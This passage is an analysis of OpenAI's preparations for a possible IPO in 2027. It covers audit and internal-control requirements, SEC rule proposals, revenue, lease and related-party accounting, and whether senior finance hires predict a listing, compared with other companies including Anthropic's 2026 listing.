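If OpenAI had listed in the fourth quarter of 2026, it would have needed audited results for 2023, 2024 and 2025. For a listing in May 2027, it no longer needs 2023 but must add an audit of 2026, the first year in which Dale has overseen the accounting for most of the year. OpenAI could use its year-end balance sheet until May 14, after which it would also need unaudited first-quarter figures.

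Auditors of private companies usually follow standards set by the accounting profession. An audit for an S-1 must follow the standards of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of listed companies, and the audit firm must be registered with the PCAOB. The SEC treats accounts audited by an unregistered firm as unaudited. If OpenAI's auditor used private-company standards for any of the three years, it would have to do more work on that year's audit.

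The auditor must also meet the independence rules of the SEC and the PCAOB, and its opinion must be clean. The SEC doesn't accept an opinion that the accounts are fair "except for" some departure from the accounting rules.

A company can list even if its auditor has "substantial doubt" about its survival, but it must then prominently describe its difficulties and a workable plan for staying in business for at least 12 months from the date of the accounts. Because OpenAI loses so much money, it has to satisfy its auditor every year that it can survive. The $110 billion it raised in February 2026, about five times its 2025 operating loss, should have made that easier.

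### When reports on controls fall due

Internal controls are the checks that catch mistakes before they reach the accounts. At SolarCity, for example, a second accountant could have recalculated the overhead ratio every quarter. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the managers of a public company to assess these controls every year. Larger companies also need their auditor's opinion on the controls.

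Neither report has to be in the S-1. *SOX Section 404 Compliance*, from the accounting firm Crowe, explains that a newly public company generally has until its second annual report to provide management's assessment, using a May 2024 IPO as an example. The same timing would apply to an OpenAI IPO in 2027.

Suppose OpenAI lists in May 2027 and its financial year ends on December 31. Its first annual report, for 2027, would be due by March 30, 2028. That report would replace the assessment of controls with a short statement that the SEC allows newly public companies a transition period. The rule's text in FindLaw's *Internal control over financial reporting* includes the wording. The second annual report, for 2028, would have to contain management's assessment of the controls as of December 31, 2028.

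OpenAI would need the auditor's opinion as soon as it became a "large accelerated filer." To qualify, a company must have been subject to the SEC's reporting rules for at least 12 months and have filed an annual report. Outside investors must also have held at least $700 million of its shares at the end of June. OpenAI would easily meet the size requirement, since $700 million is 0.14% of a company worth $500 billion.

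Companies determine their filer status on the last day of the financial year. On December 31, 2027, OpenAI would have been reporting for only about seven months, too short a time to qualify as a large accelerated filer, but it would qualify a year later. Large accelerated filers have 60 days instead of 90 to file their annual reports, so management's assessment and the auditor's opinion would both be due by March 1, 2029, about 22 months after the listing.

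A few months' difference in the listing date can move these deadlines by a year:

| Listing date | First management report on controls | First auditor's opinion on controls |
|---|---|---|
| November 2026 | For 2027, due February 29, 2028 | For 2027, due February 29, 2028 |
| January 2027 | For 2027, due March 30, 2028 | For 2028, due March 1, 2029 |
| May 2027 | For 2028, due March 1, 2029 | For 2028, due March 1, 2029 |

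In the January example, OpenAI lists using its September figures and files an annual report for 2026 that spring. That report would count as its first, so management's assessment would be due a year earlier than after a May listing.

OpenAI's executives would have to vouch for some of its procedures much sooner. *7.5 Internal Controls and Procedures*, by the accounting firm Deloitte, explains that a newly public company must provide certifications with its first periodic report. Management must also state from the start whether the company's disclosure controls work. These are the wider procedures for getting the right information into filings on time. If it listed in May 2027, OpenAI would probably have to do both that summer.

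OpenAI also could not wait until 2029 to disclose a serious flaw it already knew of in its financial controls. An auditor who finds such a flaw, called a material weakness, while checking the accounts must report it in writing to management and the board's audit committee. Companies normally disclose material weaknesses in the prospectus because investors would consider them important.

A material weakness does not prevent a listing. The accounting researcher Olga Usvyatsky wrote in *Between Headlines and Numbers* (2026) that SpaceX and other companies had gone public with ineffective controls, and that OpenAI might do the same. She added that such problems may be easier to fix while a company is still private.

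### The SEC's proposals to ease the rules

On May 19, 2026, the SEC proposed relaxing many of these requirements. *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026) would treat every newly listed company as a "non-accelerated filer" for at least five years, whatever its size. They could provide two years of audited results instead of three, and would not need an auditor's opinion on their controls. Their managers would still have to assess the controls, starting with their second annual report.

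If the SEC adopted the proposal unchanged before a listing in May 2027, OpenAI could leave its 2024 results out of the S-1. Management's assessment of the company's controls would still be due in spring 2029, but the first required audit opinion on those controls would move from 2029 to early 2033, because OpenAI could not become a large accelerated filer until the end of 2032.

OpenAI can't yet count on any of this, because the SEC took comments until July 20 and had not adopted the rules by the end of October. The release illustrates the transition with two hypothetical effective dates, January 15 and August 1, 2027. If the rules took effect on August 1, OpenAI would have to include all three years of results in an S-1 for a May listing, though it would still not need the auditor's opinion afterwards.

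The SEC argued that new companies need time to adjust and that lower costs would persuade more of them to go public. Congress gave emerging growth companies a similar five-year period in 2012, and the SEC said that period had generally not harmed investors. But it acknowledged that investors would lose a benefit. Its staff had found "strong evidence" in 2011 that an auditor's involvement makes financial reporting more reliable.

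The argument about cost is weak for a company as large as OpenAI. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found in 2025 that the burden is heavier for smaller companies relative to their size. The SEC seemed aware of this, since it asked for comments on whether the largest newly public companies should have to obtain an auditor's opinion sooner. The final rules could therefore give OpenAI little relief.

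In a letter to the SEC, the law professor George S. Georgiev (2026) supported simpler categories but opposed the proposal. He argued that lighter rules had always depended on a company being small or new, and that the SEC would make them the default for about 81% of the companies it analyzed. OpenAI would at least be new to the public markets. It might also choose to obtain an auditor's opinion if investors were nervous about its accounts.

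### Revenue shared with Microsoft

OpenAI shares revenue with Microsoft, so it has to decide whether to report sales "gross," counting everything the customer pays as revenue and the partner's share as a cost, or "net," counting only what it keeps.

Suppose a customer pays $100, a partner keeps $20, and the seller spends $40 on computing power to provide the service:

| | Gross | Net |
|---|---|---|
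| Revenue | $100 | $80 |
| Partner's share | $20 | not shown |
| Computing cost | $40 | $40 |
| Total cost | $60 | $40 |
| Gross profit | $40 | $40 |
| Gross margin | 40% | 50% |

The seller makes $40 either way, but its revenue is 25% higher under gross reporting, and its profit margin is higher under net reporting. The gross margin also depends on where the seller records the partner's $20. If the seller uses gross reporting and records the payment as a marketing expense, which is subtracted after gross profit is calculated, its gross margin rises to 60%.

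A company can't choose between gross and net revenue to flatter its results. Under ASC 606, the US accounting standard for revenue, the treatment depends on who controls the service before the customer receives it. A seller that controls it is the "principal" and reports gross, while one that only arranges for someone else to provide it is an "agent" and reports net. To determine control, accountants look at who is responsible for making the service work, who sets the price, and who bears the loss if capacity the seller has already paid for goes unsold.

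OpenAI runs ChatGPT and sets the subscription price, so it appears to be the principal, which would record the full price as revenue and Microsoft's share as a cost. But Microsoft is also a customer, because it uses OpenAI's models in its own products. A company normally has to deduct payments to a customer from its revenue, unless it receives something distinct in return at a fair price. To record Microsoft's share as a cost, OpenAI would therefore have to show what that share pays for.

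The accounting differs when Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its own cloud service. If Microsoft controls that service, it reports the full price as revenue, and OpenAI can report only what Microsoft pays it. OpenAI does not appear to have published its policy on either kind of sale. Without that policy, investors can't reliably compare OpenAI's revenue with that of a rival that also sells through cloud companies.

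### Long-term computing contracts

A contract for computing power may be a lease, a service, or both. It contains a lease if the customer controls particular equipment for a period, meaning the customer gets nearly all the benefit of the equipment and decides how to use it. If the supplier can freely switch the customer to other machines and gains by doing so, the contract is usually for a service.

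The difference between a lease and a service contract matters most for the balance sheet. Suppose a company agrees to pay $10 billion at the end of each year for five years. If the contract is a lease, the company records a debt of about $39.9 billion, at an 8% interest rate, when the equipment becomes available, along with an asset for the right to use it. If the contract is for a service, the company records the cost each year as it uses the service, and the remaining payments generally appear only in the notes to the accounts.

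Even a lease can stay off the balance sheet for years. A company that leases a data center before it is built records no debt for the lease until it can use the building. The recorded debt also excludes most payments that vary with use.

Press reports in January 2026 put OpenAI's data center commitments at $1.4 trillion, while in July Usvyatsky cited a reported total of roughly $665 billion. The figures may differ partly because some announced plans may not bind OpenAI to pay. Usvyatsky expected the SEC to take an interest in these commitments. She wanted to know when the payments fall due, whether OpenAI can reduce or cancel them, and what happens if demand falls short. OpenAI would have to answer much of this in an S-1, and investors would probably learn more from the answers than from the total.

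### Suppliers that are also investors

Microsoft is a large shareholder in OpenAI and also sells it computing power. When a company's shareholder is also its supplier, accountants have to ask whether the investment and the purchases are really separate.

For example, a chip maker might pay $10 billion for $8 billion worth of new shares in a customer at the same time as the customer agrees to buy its chips. The extra $2 billion is probably a discount on the chips, so the customer would record $8 billion for the shares and subtract the other $2 billion from the cost of the chips. To do this, the customer needs a reliable value for its own shares, which is hard to establish for a private company whose valuation is rising by hundreds of billions of dollars.

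An investor can also buy the company's products. The sales may be real, but the investor has an interest in making the company look successful. Usvyatsky wanted to know how much of OpenAI's revenue comes from such "related parties," whether they buy on the same terms as other customers, and how much OpenAI's growth depends on them.

An S-1 must disclose more about related-party transactions than private accounts usually do. SEC rules require a company to show significant related-party amounts in the financial statements themselves, and to describe transactions of more than $120,000 in which its directors, executives or large shareholders have a material interest. The accounting team therefore needs a complete list of these people and companies, and a way to find every transaction with them over several years.

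### Employee stock

A company that pays employees in stock must record the stock as an expense, even though it spends no cash. It values each award on the grant date and spreads that amount over the period the employee must work to earn it.

Many private companies add a second condition, that the employee receives the shares only if the company lists or is sold. They record no cost until that happens, then immediately record the cost for the time the employee has already worked. Suppose an employee earns a $400 award in one step after four years. If the company lists after three years, it records $300 immediately and the remaining $100 over the final year. When thousands of employees hold such awards, the charge can cause a huge loss in the first results after an IPO. The terms of OpenAI's stock awards do not appear to be public, so it is unclear whether it faces such a charge.

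OpenAI also has to justify the value it put on its stock before it had a market price. SEC staff often ask companies about stock awards made in the year or so before an IPO, because a valuation far below the IPO price suggests that the company understated its compensation expense. OpenAI's valuation was climbing quickly, so it would need evidence for the value of every award it made.

When employees sell shares, as they did in October 2025, anything the company or an existing investor pays them above the shares' value may count as pay.

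### Gains and losses on convertible stakes

The convertible interests and warrants behind OpenAI's $41.55 billion charge for 2025 give their holders a right to shares. Accounting rules require a company to treat some of these rights as debts and revalue them in every set of accounts. When the company becomes more valuable, so do the rights, and the company must record the increase as a loss. If investors hold rights worth $10 billion at the start of a year and $15 billion at the end, the company reports a $5 billion loss without having spent anything.

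These losses usually stop when the holders exchange their rights for ordinary shares, because a company doesn't revalue its own shares. OpenAI's reorganization in October 2025 may therefore have ended most of these losses, unless the company has since issued new rights of the same kind.

The S-1 for a May 2027 listing would still include the 2025 charge, even if the SEC cut the requirement to two years of results. OpenAI would want investors to focus on its operating loss and can highlight that figure, but it must also report its net loss.

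### The nonprofit's control

The reorganization also complicates OpenAI's financial history. The company that would list has existed in its present form only since October 2025, but investors need to see earlier results. SEC rules require audited accounts for a predecessor business, with no gap before the new company's accounts begin. OpenAI's accountants therefore have to connect the two periods and explain what changed. They must also separate the business's costs from the nonprofit's wherever the two shared staff or other resources.

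Dealings between the company and the OpenAI Foundation will remain related-party transactions after a listing. Two critics of the reorganization, Aguilar and Bracy (2026), pointed out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could sell all its ordinary shares and still control the board, because its control comes from a special share called Class N stock. It also has sole authority over safety and security decisions, which the company's articles do not define. Investors would need to know this, but it belongs mainly in the risk section of the prospectus.

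Aguilar and Bracy also argued that no independent appraiser had confirmed that the Foundation received fair value in the reorganization, so a court or regulator could order OpenAI to give it more shares. This risk could affect the accounts. California's attorney general approved the reorganization with conditions, but his office told Aguilar and Bracy that it was investigating OpenAI.

A company must record a cost for a legal claim if a loss is probable and it can estimate the amount. If a loss is only reasonably possible, it must describe the claim in the notes to its financial statements. An argument by campaigners doesn't meet either test by itself, but OpenAI's lawyers and accountants would have to assess the risk, write down their reasons, and update them until the listing.

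### What OpenAI was hiring people to build

OpenAI's 2026 job advertisements give some idea of the control work under way. In one, OpenAI sought a senior manager to create "readiness frameworks" for compliance with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. OpenAI already had an internal controls team within a larger group that manages financial risk. The team covered sales, computing, the monthly close and spending on AI infrastructure, among other areas.

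The new manager would keep lists matching each risk of error to the control meant to prevent it, oversee tests of those controls, and make sure staff fixed any faults. The job also involved modernizing OpenAI's systems for billing and revenue accounting. OpenAI preferred candidates who had built controls for an advertising business from scratch, ideally at a public company or one preparing for an IPO.

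Advertising shows why this work takes time. A subscription brings in a fixed amount each month, but advertising revenue may depend on millions of views or clicks, so the accounts are only as reliable as the software that counts those views and clicks. Someone has to check that the count is right, that the bill matches it, and that the payment matches the bill. These controls also have to operate for a while before anyone can test whether they work.

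OpenAI was also building a separate internal audit department. Internal auditors check other departments' work and usually report to the board, so they should not design the controls they test. OpenAI's job posting *Finance & Operations Audit Leader* described a team building internal audit "from the ground up." The person hired would examine financial reporting, revenue, tax and payroll, and investigate signs of fraud. A second posting, *Operations & Compliance Audit Leader*, put more emphasis on regulation and on risks from outside suppliers. Both jobs offered a salary of $266,000 to $295,000 plus stock.

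The wording suggests that internal audit was at an early stage, which would not necessarily delay a listing. The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have an internal audit function but gives newly listed ones a year to set it up, and Nasdaq has no such requirement.

The advertisements are undated, so it is impossible to tell whether OpenAI began this work before Dale arrived or before it submitted its draft S-1 in June. It is also unclear whether OpenAI has filled the jobs or how many people already do similar work.

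The advertisements are not evidence of a material weakness. The controls advertisement mentions fixing "deficiencies," but companies with sound controls use the same language, because testing nearly always finds something to fix. A deficiency can be as minor as a missing signature. It becomes a material weakness only if it leaves a reasonable possibility that the company will miss a significant error in its accounts.

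### What outsiders can check

OpenAI's draft S-1 is not public, so outsiders cannot check the state of its accounts. The audited figures that Zitron obtained show how much the company earned and lost in 2025, but not whether its accounts are ready for an IPO or what the SEC's staff have asked it to change.

OpenAI must publish the S-1 and its earlier drafts at least 15 days before its roadshow, the meetings at which a company presents its shares to investors. Usvyatsky suggested comparing the drafts with the public version to see what the company added or rewrote, as she and a colleague had done for SpaceX. The changes can point to subjects that worried the SEC, although a company may also make changes for its own reasons. The SEC generally publishes its letters and the company's replies a month or more after the S-1 takes effect, when the shares are already trading.

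## How well do finance hires predict a listing?

Finance hires are fair evidence that a company wants to be able to list, but they don't reliably predict when it will. Among the companies compared below, the listing came between nine months and almost four years after an important finance hire. The payments company Stripe has hired two experienced finance chiefs since 2020 and was still private at last report.

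The reasoning in January 2026 was that companies hire executives with public-company experience when they mean to go public, and OpenAI had just hired two, so it would probably list soon. OpenAI's draft S-1 in June showed that it at least wanted the option of listing, so the reasoning was right about intention. It was wrong about timing if "soon" meant the fourth quarter of 2026.

The 2013 reporting on Gaylor's move to Twitter showed that a correct guess about a listing can rest on weak evidence. Even if OpenAI goes public, the hires may have been only weak evidence that it would.

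### How much a hire should change the odds

The answer depends on how often companies with no plans to list make the same kind of hire:

odds after the news = odds before × (share of companies preparing to list that make such a hire ÷ share of other companies that make one)

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a company plans to list, and 80% of companies preparing a listing hire a new accounting chief. If 20% of similar companies with no such plans also hire one, news of a hire raises the probability that the company plans to list from 50% to 80%. If 60% of them do, the probability rises only to 57%.

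These percentages are invented, and nobody appears to have measured the real ones for large private technology companies. But even among companies of OpenAI's size with no plans to list, the share that make such hires must be fairly high, because any business that spends $34 billion a year needs someone senior to run its accounting.

How much the hires should change a reader's estimate also depends on the starting odds. Friar had said on television the week before that an IPO was "a question of when," but had given no date. A reader who already thought there was a 90% chance that OpenAI meant to list would have moved only to 92% on the less favorable assumption.

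### Hires and listing dates

The table covers finance executives at well-known technology companies, including the earlier employers of Friar, Dale and Gaylor. Each date is the month the company announced the hire or the person started.

| Company | Hire | Date | Listing | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SolarCity | Ajmere Dale, controller | February 2009 | December 2012 | 46 |
| Square | Sarah Friar, CFO | July 2012 | November 2015 | 40 |
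| Twitter | Mike Gupta, soon CFO | November 2012 | November 2013 | 12 |
| Pivotal | Cynthia Gaylor, CFO | May 2016 | April 2018 | 23 |
| Uber | Nelson Chai, CFO | August 2018 | May 2019 | 9 |
| Airbnb | Dave Stephenson, CFO | November 2018 | December 2020 | 25 |
| Stripe | Dhivya Suryadevara, CFO | August 2020 | Private at last report | – |
| Instacart | Nick Giovanni, CFO | January 2021 | September 2023 | 32 |
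| Anthropic | Krishna Rao, CFO | May 2024 | November 2026 | 30 |
| OpenAI | Sarah Friar, CFO | June 2024 | None by early December 2026 | 30 so far |
| OpenAI | Ajmere Dale and Cynthia Gaylor | January 2026 | None by early December 2026 | 11 so far |

Counting from January 2026, the shortest of these intervals would put OpenAI's listing in October 2026 and the longest in November 2029. A listing in the fourth quarter of 2026 would have come 9 to 11 months after OpenAI announced the hires, and only Uber listed that soon after its hire.

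Uber's case is also weaker evidence than it looks. The company had been without a CFO since 2015. Its chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, had already said in 2017 that he was aiming for a listing in 2019, so Chai's appointment added little information about the date.

Instacart submitted a confidential draft S-1 in May 2022, 16 months after Giovanni joined from Goldman Sachs, and then waited another 16 months to list. The draft was much more specific evidence of a listing than the hire, but it still didn't indicate when Instacart would list.

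Stripe is the best counterexample. Suryadevara had extensive public-company experience as a former CFO of General Motors. In 2023 Stripe replaced her with Steffan Tomlinson, who had been CFO of the software company Confluent when it listed in 2021. Instead of listing, Stripe has let its employees sell shares in private deals, as OpenAI did in October 2025.

Dates for chief accounting officers are harder to find. The clearest is Dale's own. Square appointed him nine months after it listed, so his appointment could not have predicted its IPO.

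A handful of chosen cases can't establish a base rate. Most of these companies are well known partly because they listed, and a different selection would give different intervals. Calculating a base rate would require identifying every large private company that made such a hire in a given period and following them all, including those that failed, sold themselves to a competitor or stayed private.

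### Research on companies that went public

*The Art of Timing* (Faralli and Finamore, 2024), from the executive search firm Russell Reynolds Associates, is the closest thing to systematic evidence on accounting chiefs. It covers the finance teams of 101 companies with the largest US IPOs of 2021. About 85% had appointed their accounting officer before the IPO, and those officers had been in the job for two years on average when the company listed. Dale would reach two years in the job in January 2028.

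Most of the accounting officers and heads of investor relations came from outside the company, and few had been through an IPO before. Dale's time at SolarCity and Gaylor's at Pivotal therefore made them more experienced than the usual hires for these jobs, which slightly supports the claim about intention.

Faralli and Finamore looked only at companies that completed an IPO. Their figures show how common accounting chiefs are among those companies, but a forecaster needs to know how many companies that hire one go on to list. The average also doesn't show how much companies varied, and 2021 was an unusually busy year for IPOs, so some may have listed sooner than planned. Russell Reynolds is paid to find executives, so it has an interest in persuading companies to hire early.

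Academic work better supports the claim about intention because it includes companies that stayed private. *Going Public and the Internal Organization of the Firm* (Bias, Lochner and colleagues, 2025) found that companies going public add managers, layers of hierarchy and administrative staff. They make most of these changes while preparing for the IPO, and growth explains only part of them.

In an earlier version of the paper, Bias, Lochner and colleagues (2022) used German social security records to study 325 IPOs between 1984 and 2015. They matched each company with private ones of similar size, past growth and industry, and compared the two groups from two years before the IPO to two years after. The share of jobs requiring expertise in finance or accounting rose by roughly 50% relative to the private companies. For example, if such jobs had started at 4% of the workforce in both groups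 and stayed there in the private companies, they would have risen to about 6% in the companies that listed.

The companies that listed also recruited more people from other public companies, which is close to what observers assumed about OpenAI. The comparison with private companies makes this pattern harder to dismiss as a side effect of growth.

But Bias and colleagues counted whole workforces over four years, while OpenAI announced two hires. Doubling an accounting department would fit the pattern they describe, but a single senior appointment might just fill a vacancy. The companies they studied were also German, and all of them completed their IPOs, so we can't tell from the results how many others built up their finance staff and then stayed private.

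A company's need for money may be a better guide to its intentions than its hiring. In *Access to Capital and the IPO Decision*, Almazan, Swem and colleagues (2025) used financial data on private US companies and found that those with greater need for outside capital were more likely to go public. Few companies have ever needed as much capital as OpenAI, and that was public knowledge before the January 2026 hires.

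### Anthropic's hires and IPO

Anthropic is the closest comparison because it was in the same business and appeared in the same Journal report. According to The Decoder, the Journal wrote that Anthropic was also expanding its finance team, and named Andrew Zloto and Kevin Chang, a former investor at the private equity firm Blackstone. Their titles and starting dates do not appear to be public, so we can't tell how long before the IPO they arrived.

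Anthropic announced Krishna Rao's appointment as CFO on May 21, 2024, and Friar joined OpenAI as CFO the following month. Rao had helped Airbnb raise more than $10 billion, including the money from its IPO. He had also worked at Blackstone, so Chang may have come through his contacts, as Dale came through Friar's, though there is no evidence that Rao and Chang overlapped there.

Reports that Anthropic was preparing an IPO were circulating by December 3, 2025, when Fortune's technology newsletter ran the headline *Anthropic plows toward an IPO* (Nusca, 2025). In February 2026 Anthropic appointed Chris Liddell, a former CFO of Microsoft and General Motors, to its board. He had played a key role in taking GM public, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Names Former Microsoft, GM Executive Liddell to Board* (2026). In its announcement, Anthropic described his judgment and his experience of large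 organizations and quoted its president on AI's growing impact on society. As in Friar's post about Dale and Gaylor, the reason given for the appointment would have applied without an IPO.

Anthropic announced on June 1 that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1, a week before OpenAI did the same. Anthropic said the submission gave it "the option to go public" after the SEC's review, depending on market conditions. It filed publicly on October 26 and listed on November 19, 171 days after announcing the draft. At the same speed, OpenAI would have listed in late November.

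Forecasts of Anthropic's timetable were slightly too early even though they came from people who knew about the preparations, so outsiders looking at job titles were unlikely to do better. In March, Bloomberg's *Claude AI Maker Anthropic Considers IPO as Soon as October* (2026) cited such people in reporting a possible October listing. In August, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic expects to match SpaceX's record IPO size or top it* (2026) reported that the public filing could come by the end of that month, which was eight weeks too early.

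By mid-2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar visible preparations. Each had a CFO who had been in the job for two years, new finance staff and a draft filing with the SEC. Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI files confidentially for IPO as AI rivals race to list* that Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley were working on OpenAI's possible listing, and both banks also appear on the cover of Anthropic's S-1. Someone who knew only these facts could not have told which company would list that year.

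### What Anthropic had in place

Anthropic and OpenAI differed most clearly in their operating results. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026, then an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17.0 billion in the third. That loss was about 3% of revenue, compared with 160% for OpenAI in 2025.

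OpenAI's results for 2026 are less certain. *Anthropic's S-1*, published by Augment, a marketplace for private companies' shares, cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had first-quarter revenue of about $5.7 billion and an operating margin of around minus 122%, which would mean an operating loss of about $7 billion. Augment warns that the figures are unaudited and that OpenAI and Anthropic may define their terms differently.

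Anthropic also had a great deal of cash. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calculated that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, with positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. That allowed it to choose when to list. OpenAI had raised $110 billion in February but was spending it much faster.

Anthropic's accountants also showed they could work fast enough for a listing. Under the 134-day limit, the end-of-June balance sheet would have expired on November 11, eight days before the shares began trading. Anthropic's first public filing did not contain full third-quarter results. Mowshowitz thought 26 days was too short to prepare them to S-1 standard and expected them in an amendment. Anthropic released them by November 3, 34 days after the quarter ended.

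Dale oversees this sort of work at OpenAI. No public information shows whether his department could have met the same deadline, so it would be wrong to say OpenAI lacked that ability.

Several apparent obstacles to an OpenAI listing did not stop Anthropic. Rijo put Anthropic's computing commitments at $895.4 billion, more than the roughly $665 billion that Usvyatsky cited for OpenAI in July. Anthropic had also recorded a loss of about $80 billion because its rising valuation increased the value of convertible notes. OpenAI took the same kind of charge in 2025.

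Anthropic's control structure is also unusual. Its S-1 describes a trust that can generally elect a majority of the board, and a single share that gives a company organized by the founders 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Buyers accepted this structure. *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic sold shares at $83 each, above its original range of $70 to $78, and increased the number on offer from 825 million to 980 million. The sale raised about $81 billion, and ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) called Anthropic the first major AI lab to go public.

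The comparison covers only two companies, but it shows that similar finance hires can precede quite different outcomes in the same year and market.

### Other reasons for OpenAI's hires

OpenAI's growth explains Dale's appointment fairly well, because its contracts raise difficult accounting questions whether or not it is public. *When to Hire a CFO* (Roberts, 2025), a start-up guide from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, describes companies recruiting more senior finance leaders as their business becomes more complex. Roberts adds that there is "no predictable timeline for an IPO," because companies now stay private longer for sound business reasons.

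Growth explains less well why OpenAI chose people from listed companies, though it may have had little choice. Few private companies are large enough to train someone to run the accounts of a business like OpenAI, so a search for someone used to that scale would lead mostly to listed companies even if OpenAI had no plans to list.

Private fundraising fits Gaylor's job better than Dale's, since OpenAI was seeking more than $100 billion when it hired her. Finance chiefs at AI companies spend much of their time on private fundraising. Muppidi and Pau, in *Anthropic's CFO Wields Power Behind the Scenes*, credit Rao with leading Anthropic through $60 billion of funding and complicated computing deals before its IPO.

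The dates weaken this explanation for the February round. Negotiations with SoftBank and Amazon were already under way when Friar announced the hires, so other people must have done much of the work. Dale's resignation from Block took effect only on February 26. OpenAI may still have hired both for later rounds.

Lenders could also be a reason for OpenAI to build a strong accounting department, but they would not need it to employ someone who had run the accounts of a listed company. OpenAI has had a $4 billion credit line from a group of banks since October 2024, and its spending plans gave it reason to borrow far more. Banks usually want audited accounts every year, and figures during the year to show that the borrower is keeping to the terms of the loan. However, they generally accept an audit done to private-company standards.

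Friar picked Dale because they had worked together for more than two years at Square, which made him less of a risk than a stranger. That doesn't explain why OpenAI wanted a new accounting chief in January 2026, or why it chose Gaylor, who does not appear to have worked with Friar before.

All of these explanations are compatible with an IPO. A company that needs enormous amounts of capital is likely to raise money privately, borrow, strengthen its accounting and consider a listing. Most likely, OpenAI needed both executives anyway, and the prospect of a listing affected when it hired them and what experience it looked for. Gaylor's appointment is slightly better evidence of that influence than Dale's, because a private company can more easily do without a senior investor relations executive than without an accounting chief.

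### Evidence that would settle it

The most direct evidence would be what OpenAI told the candidates. A job description that mentioned SEC reporting or an IPO would be much stronger evidence than their past employers, and so would stock awards that pay out only if the company lists. Companies usually have to attach their agreements with top executives to an S-1, so Dale's terms may become public if OpenAI files one.

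Knowing when OpenAI began recruiting for the two posts would also help. If it started just after the reorganization of October 2025, when a listing first became practical, that would suggest the hires were connected to an IPO. A search that began a year earlier, or a vacancy left by a departing accounting chief, would suggest ordinary needs.

The auditor's work could show whether OpenAI was preparing for an IPO or responding to lenders' demands. A private company has little reason to pay for audits to public-company standards unless it expects to sell securities to the public. If OpenAI's auditor was already re-auditing its 2023 and 2024 accounts to those standards in January 2026, the company was seriously preparing to list before Dale arrived.

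Less senior finance hires would be informative for the same reason. Private companies need accountants and people who can talk to investors, but they don't need a manager to prepare quarterly reports for the SEC. OpenAI's advertisement for someone to build "readiness frameworks" for the Sarbanes-Oxley Act is better evidence of an intention to list than either senior appointment, because most of that law's requirements apply only to public companies. The advertisement would be more useful if it had a date.

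## Why did OpenAI not list in 2026?

OpenAI put off its IPO mainly because its executives hoped for calmer markets and a higher price in 2027, and because it had raised enough private money to wait. Friar had doubted since early 2026 that the company would be ready, partly because it still had procedural work to do. After the spring, though, press reports hardly mentioned the accounts and instead cited an unsettled stock market, Altman's hope for a $1 trillion valuation and, from September, public alarm about AI safety.

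### Friar's doubts

On April 5 The Information reported that Friar had told colleagues earlier in the year that OpenAI would not be ready to go public in 2026. She cited unfinished procedural and organizational work, according to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI CFO reportedly questions Altman's $600 billion spending and 2026 IPO timeline*, which summarizes Reuters' account of the article. She also questioned whether OpenAI needed to spend so much on AI servers and whether its slowing revenue growth could support the cost. Reuters could not verify the report, and OpenAI did not immediately reply to its request for comment.

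OpenAI planned to spend as much as $600 billion over five years, or $120 billion a year on average. That was about five times its annual revenue, based on the roughly $2 billion a month it was bringing in. Business Chief's *Why are OpenAI's Executives Divided on its IPO?* cites predictions that the company would use up more than $200 billion before generating cash. PitchBook (2026), which researches private companies, put OpenAI's infrastructure obligations at $1.15 trillion, well above the planned $600 billion, perhaps because it counted more years or less binding agreements.

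Friar was also uneasy about the source of the money. Much of the $122 billion OpenAI had just raised was due to come from Amazon and Nvidia, which also supply it with cloud computing and chips, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI IPO Tensions* (2026). If demand for AI fell, OpenAI's revenue and its backers' ability to invest would probably fall together.

Around May 1 the Journal published a profile of Friar. Gizmodo's summary, *OpenAI's CFO Reportedly Wants to Delay the IPO from 2026 to 2027*, reports that she had privately suggested waiting until 2027 and warned that OpenAI could not yet meet the "rigorous reporting standards" for public companies. This is the closest any report comes to naming accounting as an obstacle. Friar and other senior executives were working to tighten cost controls and strengthen financial oversight, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI IPO Delay To 2027*.

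The Information and the Journal both relied on unnamed sources, possibly the same ones, and neither seems to have identified a specific weakness in OpenAI's accounts. But their reports fit the 2027 listing that Friar reportedly had in mind in October 2025.

In public she sounded more confident. She told the Associated Press in April that OpenAI was "acting with the good hygiene of a public company", giving the way it measured revenue as an example, and said, "I want us to be ready" (quoted in ABC News, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026). This is consistent with her reported doubts, because a company can measure its revenue correctly and still struggle to produce full accounts on time.

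### Altman's case for listing sooner

Altman wanted to list as early as the fourth quarter of 2026. He argued mainly that OpenAI needed a great deal of capital, which was why he had called an IPO its "most likely path" in the autumn of 2025. Friar agreed about the need for capital. She told the Associated Press that the public markets were "much bigger than the private markets," and that this mattered if computing power was a competitive advantage. But she and Altman disagreed over when to list and how much to spend.

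Competition with Anthropic was another reason to hurry. According to Gizmodo's summary, banks told both companies that "whoever makes it to market first will get to define the new industry." The banks had a financial interest in giving this advice, because they earn fees when companies list.

There was also an argument for Altman's spending. OpenAI's profit margins were lower in 2025 because it had to buy expensive computing power at the last minute, according to Zitron's summary of a report by The Information. Signing contracts early avoids that cost, but it leaves the company with large bills if demand is lower than expected.

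By the end of April, OpenAI was also responding to reports that it had missed several monthly revenue targets and a goal of 1 billion weekly ChatGPT users. A spokesman told the Journal that the company had met its first-quarter revenue goals, and that its internal goals differed from those its investors knew about. Friar told Bloomberg on April 30, "We feel like we're beating our plan at the highest level," but added that she would not claim to have hit every target, because a young business is hard to forecast (*OpenAI CFO Sees 'Vertical Wall of Demand' for Products*, 2026).

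Altman and Friar also jointly denied any friction between them. PitchBook considered this denial more informative than the missed revenue target. That seems doubtful, since almost any company would deny friction between its chief executive and finance chief. None of these replies included a promise that OpenAI would be ready to list in 2026.

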